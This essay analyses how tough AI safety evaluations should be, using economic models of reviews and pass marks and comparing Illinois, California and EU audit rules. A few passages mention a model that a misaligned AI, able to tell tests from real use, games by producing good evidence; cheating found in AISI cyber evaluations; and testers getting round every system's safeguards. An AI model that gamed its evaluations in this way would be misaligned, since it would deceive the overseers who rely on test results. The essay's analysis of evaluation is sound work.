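Each step lowers a safe developer's pass rate by ten points, but the second step raises the ratio twice as much as the first. At a prior of 0.2, the price after a pass rises from 0.333 to 0.368 and then to 0.429. If a developer gains anything by making the evaluation slightly tougher, it gains more by making it tougher still.

The general formula, when buyers have no private signals, is

R = (1 − τ)²q ÷ (1 − τ − κ(1 − q)) + τ²q ÷ (τ + κ(1 − q)),

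where q is the prior, τ is toughness (the share of safe systems that fail) and κ is accuracy (the gap between the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems). Both terms are convex in τ, and so is their sum. When buyers do have private signals, the developer also decides after each result which of them to sell to. That means taking the highest of several convex curves, which is itself convex, so the result still holds.

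| Prior | No evaluation | Softest | Neutral | Toughest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.821 |

*Expected revenue of a safe developer. Own calculation: no private signals, evidence as described above.*

The toughest evaluation earns the most revenue when buyers are sceptical, because a pass can then raise the price further. When buyers are already favourable, the softest earns the most. With these numbers, being evaluated at all matters much more than how tough the evaluation is. At a prior of 0.2, each of the three evaluations raises revenue by at least 40 per cent, and the toughest earns only 7 per cent more than the softest.

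Toughness matters more when the evaluation is accurate and buyers are very doubtful. Suppose the evaluator draws two pieces of evidence, each right with probability 0.9, and buyers initially put the probability that the developer is safe at 0.05. A safe developer then earns 0.66 with the toughest evaluation and 0.21 with the softest (own calculation). Gill and Sgroi find cases where the difference exceeds half of the highest possible revenue.

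In the later version of the model, the toughest evaluation passes no unsafe systems, so a pass proves that the system is safe. No AI evaluator can promise that, but Gill and Sgroi also show that if only some levels of toughness are available, the developer still picks the toughest or softest of those.

### What buyers know, and what the evaluator misses

Gill and Sgroi find that the softest evaluation is best when buyers' private signals are very accurate. Most buyers of a safe product have then already learned that it is good, so the developer gains little by risking a fail. When signals are nearly worthless, the best choice depends on whether the prior is above or below 0.5.

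Between these extremes, the toughest evaluation can have a large advantage. Suppose the prior is 0.5, buyers' private signals are right with probability 0.7, and each of the evaluator's two pieces of evidence is right with probability 0.8. After a pass in the toughest evaluation, the developer can sell to everybody at 0.87. After a pass in the softest, it would have to charge 0.53 to keep the buyers with bad signals, so it does better to sell at 0.86 to the 70 per cent with good ones. Averaged over passes and fails, a safe developer earns 0.68 with the toughest evaluation and 0.58 with the softest. The softest earns more once private signals are right more than about 78 per cent of the time (own calculation). When the evaluation itself is very inaccurate, Gill and Sgroi find that the better choice switches back and forth several times as private signals improve.

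The dividing line of 0.5 assumes that the evaluator recognises safe and unsafe systems equally well. AI evaluators may be worse at recognising unsafe ones, because a weak search misses dangerous capabilities. If an unsafe system in the example yielded good, blank and bad evidence with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the dividing line would fall to one third (own calculation from Gill and Sgroi's formula). A developer facing buyers with a prior of 0.4 should then switch from the toughest evaluation to the softest, because a pass would be less convincing however tough the evaluator was about blank evidence.

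An AI system may also behave well because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Both get nothing if the evaluator does not deploy the AI. After deployment, the AI gets 1 for taking its preferred action, while the evaluator gets 1 or −1 depending on what the AI does. A good evaluation leaves the AI unable to tell a test from real use. If it can tell, an unsafe AI can deliberately produce good evidence. Gill and Sgroi treat the chance of such evidence as fixed, so their models do not cover a product that can manipulate its own review. A brief search found no paper that applies either of their models to AI evaluation, and the 2025 paper was the closest work it found.

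Gill and Sgroi's evidence that companies behave as the pricing model predicts consists of illustrations. Microsoft launched Windows 7 in 2009 with an early preview by a blogger known for liking its products. Buyers knew earlier versions of Windows well, so a soft review fits the model. In 2003 Microsoft offered the PC version of the game *Halo* to GameSpy, a review site that had listed the original among the 25 most overrated games ever. Most PC owners had not played the original, and a different company had made the conversion, so they probably had little information of their own about its quality and a tough reviewer made sense. Gill and Sgroi picked these cases to show how the model might apply, and two launches by one company cannot show that the model predicts what other companies do.

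### What a price could be for an AI system

Some AI developers sell access at a price they could change after an evaluation, but the model applies if any term of the deal can change with the buyer's confidence. Gill and Sgroi mention ownership stakes, salaries and the compromises a politician makes to get a policy through. Several terms could play this role for an AI system.

Licence terms are the closest thing to an ordinary price. After its system passes a tough evaluation, a developer could ask for a longer contract or accept less liability for mistakes. If the system fails, the developer could offer refunds or make the contract easy to cancel.

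Deployment limits work similarly. A hospital that trusts a system a little might let it draft letters for a doctor to check, while one that trusts it more might let it book appointments unsupervised. The developer earns more as the customer removes restrictions. A regulator can also approve a system for only some users or tasks. If the regulator can only approve or refuse, the sequential model is a better guide than the pricing model.

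A developer might also benefit from lower insurance premiums. An insurer such as AIUC should charge less to cover a system that it thinks is probably safe, and the saving makes the system worth more to its users. But the insurer sets the premium, and the developer gains from the saving only if it can raise its own price.

These terms can compensate an observer for doubt only up to a point. In the pricing model, the worst outcome for a buyer is a worthless product, but an unsafe AI system may cause losses far greater than its price. Suppose a safe system is worth 1 to a buyer and an unsafe one costs the buyer 9. The buyer will then take the system, even for free, only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. With the evidence from the revenue table and a prior of 0.8, a pass in the softest evaluation raises that probability to only 0.889, so the developer sells nothing. A pass in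 the toughest raises it to 0.923, and expected revenue is 0.14 (own calculation, with the loss added to the model). Without the loss, the softest evaluation was the better choice at this prior. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for toughness even when buyers are fairly confident. The developer could instead promise to compensate the buyer, which would cost little for a developer that was sure its system was safe and had the money to pay.

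Research on hiring also suggests that adjustable terms favour hard tests. Hancart (2025), in *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission*, studies two firms that compete for candidates by announcing a test and an acceptance rule. Candidates know their own ability and can apply to only one firm. Hancart separates a test's accuracy from its difficulty, much as Gill and Sgroi do, but here the firms deciding whom to accept also choose the test.

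If wages are fixed and each firm can only accept or reject applicants, both firms choose tests that are as accurate and as easy as possible. A firm with a harder test would have to accept more of the people who failed it, or nobody would apply, and that leniency attracts weak candidates most. If the firms can also offer different wages, they compete on pay and hire only those who pass. The harder test then attracts strong candidates, and both firms use the most difficult one available.

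Limited places also push firms towards harder tests, even when wages are fixed. This may apply to AI customers, since a company that wants one AI supplier has one place to fill. However, Hancart did not write about AI, and the model has too many candidates for them to bargain, whereas only a few developers sell the most capable systems.

### When an unsafe developer cannot copy for free

In Gill and Sgroi's models, safe and unsafe developers choose the same evaluation, so observers can learn about a developer only from the result. Gill and Sgroi argue that both kinds must choose the same evaluation if copying is free. If only safe developers took the toughest evaluation, observers would trust anyone who took it, so unsafe developers would take it too.

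In the sequential model, an unsafe developer hardly needs that incentive, because an evaluation can raise its chance of endorsement. With one observer and signals that are right with probability 0.7, an unsafe system wins the endorsement 30 per cent of the time without an evaluation and 51 per cent of the time with one just tougher than neutral. In the pricing model, an unsafe developer copies the safe one only because refusing evaluation would reveal that it is unsafe. At a prior of 0.2, it earns 0.175 with the toughest evaluation, compared with 0.200 if nobody were evaluated (own calculations).

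If developers can freely copy each other's choice of evaluation, and observers assume that anyone who departs from the usual one is unsafe, every developer will stick to it, whether it is tough or easy. Gill and Sgroi assume that developers settle on whatever evaluation a safe one would prefer, reasoning that only an unsafe developer wants to be mistaken for a safe one. This is plausible, but an industry used to easy evaluations might keep them for years if customers did not reward anyone for trying a tougher one.

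A developer that submits an unsafe system for evaluation may have to delay its release, pay for new safeguards or explain a public failure. Suppose an endorsement is worth 1 to the developer, and failing means getting no endorsement and losing a further amount k. Not applying is worth 0, so an unsafe developer will stay away if its chance of passing is less than k times its chance of failing.

| Evaluation | Smallest k that deters an unsafe developer | Expected gain of a safe developer at that k |
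|---|---|---|
| Toughest | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Neutral | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Easiest | 1.04 | 0.82 |

*Own calculation: evidence right with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example.*

If the penalty for failing is small, the toughest evaluation is the only one of the three that keeps unsafe developers away, so choosing it is itself a signal of safety. If the penalty is large, an easy evaluation deters them just as well and wrongly fails far fewer safe systems. A safe system fails the toughest evaluation about half the time, so a large penalty could drive its developer away too. When nobody learns of a failure and it has no other consequences, the penalty k is zero and none of the evaluations deters anyone.

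Fees can also separate developers. *Oligopolistic Certification* (Hvide, 2009) models certifiers that offer tests of different difficulty and compete on price. Sellers of good products choose the hard test and pay more for it, while sellers of poor products choose the easy one. In such a market, an observer could learn something from a developer's choice of evaluator before seeing the result.

An AI company may be unsure what its own test results mean, so it rarely knows its system as well as Gill and Sgroi assume. This weakens the reason for choosing a tough evaluation, or any evaluation. As Gill and Sgroi explain, a developer that knew no more than its buyers would on average gain nothing from testing, because the higher price after a pass would exactly offset the lower price after a fail. The expected gain comes from the developer being rightly more confident in its system than buyers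 are.

Later papers study developers with partial knowledge who can choose how informative the evaluation is, as well as how tough. Hedlund (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, finds that either the choice of evaluation reveals what the developer knows, or the evaluation reveals the whole truth. A more confident developer is more willing to be examined closely, and a less confident one cannot imitate it without running a bigger risk of exposure. But this finding depends on a perfect evaluation being possible. Kosenko (2023) shows by example that when no perfect evaluation is possible, observers may learn little from either the choice of evaluation or its result.

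The cost of running an evaluation can also keep a developer's choice of evaluation from revealing its confidence. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) allows favourable and unfavourable evidence to cost different amounts to produce. If favourable evidence is not much more expensive, developers with different degrees of confidence choose different evaluations, and all but the least confident choose a more informative one than they would if observers already shared their private knowledge. If favourable evidence is much more expensive, a confident developer expects to pay for a lot of it and may choose the same evaluation as everyone else. Observers can then learn less than they would from a developer with no private knowledge.

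In AI, either favourable or unfavourable evidence could cost a developer more. Finding a dangerous capability may force the developer to delay a launch and build new safeguards, which makes unfavourable evidence more expensive and encourages confident developers to seek close examination. But favourable evidence comes from a long search that finds no dangerous capability, whereas a search of an unsafe system may find one early and end there. If searching costs more than delay, even a developer with good reason to trust its system may choose a short evaluation.

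## The case for letting observers set the difficulty

The evaluation a developer prefers can have no benefit for the observer it persuades. In the sequential model, the observer starts undecided and has a private signal that is right with probability 0.7. Suppose this observer gains 1 from endorsing a safe system, loses 1 from endorsing an unsafe one, and gets nothing from declining. Without an evaluation, the observer follows the signal and endorses 70 of every 100 safe systems and 30 of every 100 unsafe ones, for an average gain of (70 − 30) ÷ 200, or 0.20 per system.

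A safe developer does best here with an evaluation just tougher than neutral, as Gill and Sgroi's model implies. This evaluation raises the number of safe systems the observer endorses from 70 to 91, and the number of unsafe ones from 30 to 51. The 21 extra correct endorsements and 21 extra mistaken ones cancel out, so the observer still gets 0.20 (own calculation).

A pass barely persuades an observer with a bad signal, so that observer gains almost nothing by endorsing. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gained nothing for the same reason.

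The toughest and easiest evaluations are each worth 0.242 to the observer. A pass on the toughest persuades observers with bad signals to endorse, which adds about 15 safe systems and only 6 unsafe ones. A fail on the easiest dissuades observers with good signals from endorsing, which avoids about 15 unsafe systems but gives up 6 safe ones.

### How the stakes change the best evaluation

The tie between the toughest and the easiest evaluation disappears when a mistake costs more than a success brings in.

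| Loss from endorsing an unsafe system | No evaluation | Easiest | Just tougher than neutral | Toughest | Both pieces of evidence published | Pass/fail option a safe developer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.242 | 0.20 | 0.242 | 0.284 | Just tougher than neutral |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.176 | No evaluation |
| 3 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.131 | Easiest |

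*Value to the observer. Own calculation: prior 0.5, gain of 1 from endorsing a safe system, signals and evidence right with probability 0.7.*

With a loss of 2, the observer's threshold for endorsing is two thirds. A good signal alone is enough to reach it, so the observer would endorse many systems without an evaluation and mainly needs a warning about the bad ones. Failing the easiest evaluation is the clearest warning. With a loss of 3, the threshold is three quarters and a good signal is no longer enough. The observer then needs more evidence that a system is good, and passing the toughest evaluation is the strongest evidence.

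In each row, the pass/fail option that a safe developer prefers is worth less to the observer than the other options, or worth no more than having no evaluation. When the loss is 3, for example, a safe system wins the endorsement 64 per cent of the time with the easiest evaluation and 34 per cent of the time with the toughest.

Bystanders, who neither buy nor approve the system, may want yet another level of difficulty. If the observer loses only 1 from a mistake, the toughest evaluation raises the number of unsafe systems in use from 30 in every 100 to 36, because it can only add endorsements. The easiest evaluation cuts the number to 15. A bystander who would be harmed by an unsafe system should therefore prefer the easiest evaluation to the toughest if the observer would otherwise rely on a private signal. If the observer would otherwise decline everything, any evaluation that leads to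 endorsements increases the bystander's risk.

No single pass mark suits everyone, so a regulator who chooses one has to decide whose losses count. Publishing both pieces of evidence avoids that decision, and in the table it is always at least as good for the observer as the best pass/fail evaluation. But the observer has to be able to interpret the evidence, and a hospital buying a chatbot may not know how to use a set of hacking scores.

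### How a pass mark changes investment in safety

The calculations so far assume that a system's safety is fixed before the evaluation begins. But a developer that knows the pass mark in advance can spend more on safety to meet it, or decide that meeting it is not worth the cost.

Economists have studied this choice mostly in the context of schools. In Costrell's *A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (1994), students decide whether to do the work needed for a diploma, and employers see only who has one. When the standard rises, students who still meet it work harder, while those who give up work less. Where to set it depends on how much the policymaker cares about each group, and a more egalitarian policymaker sets it lower.

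Costrell's students know whether they will meet the standard. AI developers face evaluations that make mistakes, and Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, studies that case. A person preparing for a test chooses a level of performance x, which costs c(x). The assessor measures it with some error and grants a reward v if the measurement exceeds the pass mark. The person therefore maximises

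P(pass | x) × v − c(x).

This expression can have two peaks. At the higher one, the person performs above the pass mark and fears failing through bad luck. At the lower one, the person performs below the pass mark, makes little effort, and hopes to pass by luck. Raising the pass mark makes the lower peak relatively more attractive, until at some point the person switches to it and their effort drops suddenly.

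Suppose a pass is worth 1 to a developer, a safety level of x costs 0.05x², and the evaluator's error follows a normal distribution.

| Pass mark | Standard deviation of the error | Safety level the developer chooses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 87% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 69% |
| 3.25 | 1 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| 3.25 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 89% |

*Own calculation from Bertola's model.*

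As the pass mark rises from 1 to 3, the developer produces a safer system. At 3.25, the developer gives up, because serious preparation would cost 0.67 and bring a 66 per cent chance of earning 1, an expected gain of only 0.66. If the evaluator's error is halved, the developer prepares seriously again and aims higher than at any of the lower marks. A regulator who wants to raise the pass mark may therefore first have to pay for a more accurate evaluation.

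Bertola also considers an assessor who faces many people, some of whom need more effort than others to perform well. If accurate assessment takes a lot of resources, the assessor should let some of them settle for the lower peak. Relatively few people should then perform close to the pass mark. Results from a standard exam that about half the candidates passed had this pattern. This gives the model some support, although examiners who avoid awarding borderline scores could produce a similar gap.

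The model holds the reward, v, fixed, which makes high pass marks look worse than they may be for AI. Passing a tougher evaluation is usually worth more, so v should rise with the pass mark, and the developer would keep trying for longer. The model also assumes that the evaluator measures safety itself. A developer can prepare for a published benchmark without making its system any safer, and a higher pass mark then leads to more of this preparation.

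### When a weak standard lowers safety

A pass mark that is too low can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Each can spend money to make the system safer, and they share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

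In the simplest version, safety is the product's only feature. Suppose each of the two companies receives 2 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 1, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8, which is lower than its current level. The general-purpose developer can then add no safety and leave the specialist to add all 1.8. The specialist does so because its only alternative is to leave the market, and it earns 2 × 1.8 − 1.8² = 0.36. The developer earns 3.6 instead of 3, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

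With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by adding nothing. A minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. A minimum above 2 raises safety, until at 8 neither company can make a profit and both withdraw (own calculation, with the revenue split fixed in advance).

A minimum for both companies removes the problem. If the developer must reach 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. Safety is higher and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to invest.

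According to Laufer and colleagues, the backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as the general-purpose developer would have invested something in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. The regulator in their model measures safety perfectly and punishes every violation. Real evaluators do neither, so a developer that relies on a specialist to meet the standard may end up with a product that passes the evaluation without being as safe as the standard requires. The specialist must also be able to make up for what the developer leaves out. A hospital software company can add a check on drug doses, but it probably can't remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

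The risk in Bertola's model is a pass mark that is too high, while in this one it is a pass mark that is too low for one company in the chain. In both, the regulator can get more safety by choosing the pass mark itself than by leaving the choice to the developer, provided that it also considers how accurate the evaluation is and who has to pass it.

### What an assurance level measures

Observers could also say how thoroughly they want a developer's claims checked. The AI Assurance Levels, proposed in January 2026, are a scale of thoroughness for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. An auditor would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and would have access to non-public information.

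The scale has four levels, and observers can have more confidence in the auditor's findings at higher levels. Level 1 is the recommended baseline for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The highest levels depend on auditing methods that are not yet ready.

As used here, a level measures the accuracy of an audit, not the strictness of its standard. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a company meets a very lax standard, so an observer who asks for Level 2 still needs to know which standard the auditor used.

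Giving an auditor more access can still make a pass harder to get, since the auditor will find more. But if developers have to prove that they meet a demanding standard, more access may help a careful developer pass.

### Illinois

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The annual audits begin in 2028.

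The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive details removed.

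Developers set their own pass mark. Each developer must write and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company could therefore choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach, follow its framework exactly, and receive a clean report.

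Some provisions limit this freedom. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules help observers see the difficulty the developer has chosen, but do not let them set it.

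The law may even give developers a reason to promise less, since a company with a more demanding framework has more ways to violate it. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A published finding that a company broke its own rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

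The act also does not require an outside body to test the models. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The annual audit covers the developer's compliance and internal controls, so a developer can pass it even if no outsider has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

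Illinois regulates the companies that train frontier models, so it avoids the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. But a standard that the developer writes for itself would also lack the benefits of the minimum that the regulator sets in that model.

### California

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Neither requires any developer to undergo an evaluation.

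SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them. The agency decides which applicants qualify, but each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use. Developers decide whether to use a verification organization.

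Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given an evaluation's result more weight. In 2025 the bill had private bodies certify AI models and applications, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This protection would have made certification valuable and given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

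A later version of the bill would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. A California Assembly committee analysis refers to assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The commission was the closest the bill came to letting a public body set the difficulty, but the law that passed omits it. Under that law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider how demanding the audit was when deciding how much it proves, so the difficulty is judged after the event.

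The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether an AI company has the internal controls that state law requires. They must register with the state from 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist.

AB 1405 requires an auditor, when registering, to explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor's report to the company must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. An observer who saw such a report could judge how thorough the audit was, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report.

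Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements. The laws create the evaluators but leave the standard for passing to be set later.

### The European code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, meaning severe harm on a large scale, in addition to running their own tests.

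Under the code, a developer may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also covers accuracy, including through the 20 business days mentioned earlier, and calls for evaluators to have adequate access and resources. The developer still largely decides how tough the evaluation is. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and explains which it considers acceptable. The European Commission's AI Office can examine that reasoning and may challenge the developer's choice. Illinois's audit has no equivalent step.

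### Will developers stay away?

Developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme, and they are more likely to refuse a more demanding one. When the observer loses 2 from a mistake, a safe system wins the endorsement 70 per cent of the time without an evaluation and 64 per cent with the easiest evaluation, which is the pass/fail evaluation the observer likes best. A developer with a choice would decline, and the observer would be left with 0.05 instead of 0.166.

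The objection is not always a reason to lower the bar. When the observer loses 1 from a mistake, the toughest and the easiest evaluations are equally valuable to it. A safe developer would accept the toughest, which raises its chance of endorsement from 70 to 85 per cent, but reject the easiest, which lowers it to 64 per cent. The observer can therefore get the toughest evaluation by asking for it.

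Publishing the evidence also helps a safe developer. At a loss of 2, it has a 78 per cent chance of endorsement if the evaluator publishes both pieces of evidence, compared with 70 per cent if it stays away. At a loss of 3, it has a 34 per cent chance, compared with none if it stays away (own calculations). So in all three rows of the first table, a safe developer would rather have both pieces of evidence published than have no evaluation.

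Observers can also refuse to endorse any system that has not passed the evaluation they chose. They lose little by refusing when the stakes are high. With a loss of 3, the observer would decline an unevaluated system anyway, so the developer has to accept the observer's terms or lose the endorsement. With a loss of 2, the observer gives up 0.05 by refusing, and the developer may guess that the observer will give in. A large customer or a regulator who deals with many developers has more reason to hold firm, because giving in once would encourage other developers to wait.

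Letting observers set the difficulty works only if the developer needs those particular observers' endorsement. If a hospital group insists on a demanding evaluation, the developer may prefer to sell to everyone else. A legal duty such as the one in Illinois prevents developers from avoiding the audit, but if a state set a very strict standard, some might leave or stop offering their newest models there. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies also withdraw when the minimum is high enough.

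### Will regulators know where to set the bar?

Regulators know less about AI systems than the companies that build them, and the field changes quickly. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators AB 1405 was "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards. In her view, a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust.

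Setting the pass mark too high may be much worse than setting it too low. In the example from Bertola's model, a pass mark of 3 instead of 3.2 reduces safety a little, while a pass mark of 3.25 eliminates nearly all of it. A regulator who is unsure of developers' costs should therefore stay some distance below the pass mark at which they would give up. This advice is weaker if developers have other reasons to invest in safety, because giving up on the pass mark would not then reduce their effort to almost nothing.

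Governments could also choose the difficulty without having to know how to measure it, by leaving the methods to specialists. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal for this called regulatory markets. The government sets targets for outcomes and requires AI companies to hire a licensed private regulator, which checks whether the companies meet those targets. The private regulators compete to develop better methods.

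In one model, each private regulator chooses whether to pay for high-quality evaluation, and AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to take precautions. Some companies always take precautions, some never do, and others do so only when they face a regulator that could catch them if they didn't.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can undermine the market. If good regulators deter the third group of companies, the regulators catch nobody and earn no bounties. They then have no reason to pay for good evaluation, and when they stop paying for it, the companies become unsafe again.

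Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. A good regulator then earns money even when every company behaves well, while a careless one risks losing its pay. If the payment is larger than the extra cost of high-quality evaluation, the regulator will choose high quality.

They find that such a market balances safety against unnecessary delay better than direct regulation does when the government is uncertain about the risks. The market can still slow companies down unnecessarily if the real danger is small and skipping precautions would save a lot of time. Generous payments make this more likely, so they recommend moderate payments unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders.

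The scheme depends on the government finding out what the private regulators missed, which may be easy after a public accident. But to detect a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet, the government would need to run accurate evaluations of its own, and that takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

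## The case against treating any current evaluation as an endorsement

A regulator who sets the pass mark needs an evaluation that reliably distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones. If the evaluation does this badly, moving the pass mark achieves little, and passing is a poor reason to endorse a system, however difficult the evaluation is to pass.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the leading evaluators, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify systems, meaning to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The same wording was still on its website in July 2026, though an old page left online is weaker evidence than a new statement. The position goes back to AISI's first months. In February 2024, the trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI meant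 its evaluations as early warnings of harm, not as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe".

Evaluators also lack a common method. OpenAI and Anthropic both submit models to AISI but object that its tests differ from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

### Why the pass mark stops mattering

In the example that introduced Bayes' rule, each of the evaluator's two pieces of evidence was right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each is right 55 per cent of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

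| Evaluation | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toughest (φ = 0) | 30% | 20% | 0.599 | 0.467 |
| Neutral (φ = 0.5) | 55% | 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Easiest (φ = 1) | 80% | 70% | 0.533 | 0.401 |

*Own calculation: prior 0.5, each piece of evidence right with probability 0.55.*

A pass in the toughest evaluation used to raise the probability of safety to 0.845, and now raises it to 0.599. A fail in the easiest used to lower it to 0.155, and now lowers it to 0.401. If q is the probability that a piece of evidence is right, then

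P(pass | safe) = q² + 2q(1 − q)φ
P(pass | unsafe) = (1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)φ.

The pass rates of safe and unsafe systems differ by 2q − 1, whatever the value of φ. As q falls towards 0.5, the two rates converge, and the posteriors after a pass and after a fail both approach the prior at every level of toughness.

This undermines Gill and Sgroi's case for a tough evaluation, which relied on a pass outweighing a customer's bad experience. Even a pass in the toughest evaluation now outweighs a customer's private signal only if that signal is right less than 60 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent (own calculation).

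An evaluator can make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. Eleven independent pieces of evidence, all favourable, would raise the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.9 (own calculation), though tests that miss the same problems would raise it much less.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think evaluations not only prove little but also do harm. In their view, evaluators accept that developers may carry on until somebody shows a particular system is dangerous. Because so many experts fear a catastrophe, these critics want developers to prove their systems are safe before going ahead.

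In the table, the probability of safety ends up between 0.40 and 0.60, however tough the evaluation is and whatever its result. No result would therefore be enough if a developer had to show a 0.9 probability of safety before a release, or if a regulator had to show a 0.9 probability of danger to stop one. In both cases, the burden of proof would decide whether the release goes ahead, regardless of the evaluation.

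Defenders of evaluation reply that evaluators did not decide who bears the burden of proof. Companies may generally sell a product unless a law forbids it, and a law that shifted the burden to developers would still need skilled evaluators to check their proof. The United States regulated drugs for decades before it required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective.

I find the reply fair as a defence of the evaluators, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. If AISI is right about the science, no developer can yet prove by evaluation that its system is safe. Moving the burden of proof to developers would then amount to a ban on the most capable systems until evaluations improve. Many critics would welcome that, but people who expect large benefits from AI would see it as a reason to leave the burden where it is.

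### What a model did and what it can do

An evaluator sees what a model did under particular conditions, but a safety claim is often about the most the model could do. AISI lists several ways to get more out of a model, including better instructions, extra training, and software that lets it use tools. AISI says it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated user could achieve.

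AISI reported in July 2026 that, in the cyber tests described earlier, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget understates the abilities of each generation by more than the last. AISI proposes raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. That may be expensive, since AISI estimates that a week of human work could take a model billions of tokens.

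Evaluators save money by starting with cheap tests. In AISI's 2024 scheme, light automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result leads to deeper tests that can take several weeks. Suppose the light tests flag six in ten dangerous models, and the deep tests would flag nine in ten. Models that pass the light tests never get the deep ones, so the procedure catches at most six in ten dangerous models. If there are no false alarms, a pass raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.5 to at most 0.71, compared with 0.91 if every model had the deep tests (own calculation). AISI lists it as an open question when the lighter tests give false negatives.

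Cheating makes evaluation results harder to interpret. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. When cheating occurs, the score depends on how the evaluator counts it, as it did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

A strict pass mark can also hide real differences between systems. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system would therefore have failed a test that required safeguards nobody could get round. But the time the testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is useful to know even if no system deserves a pass.

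None of these findings gives a false-pass rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know which of the models that passed were dangerous.

### Training towards the test

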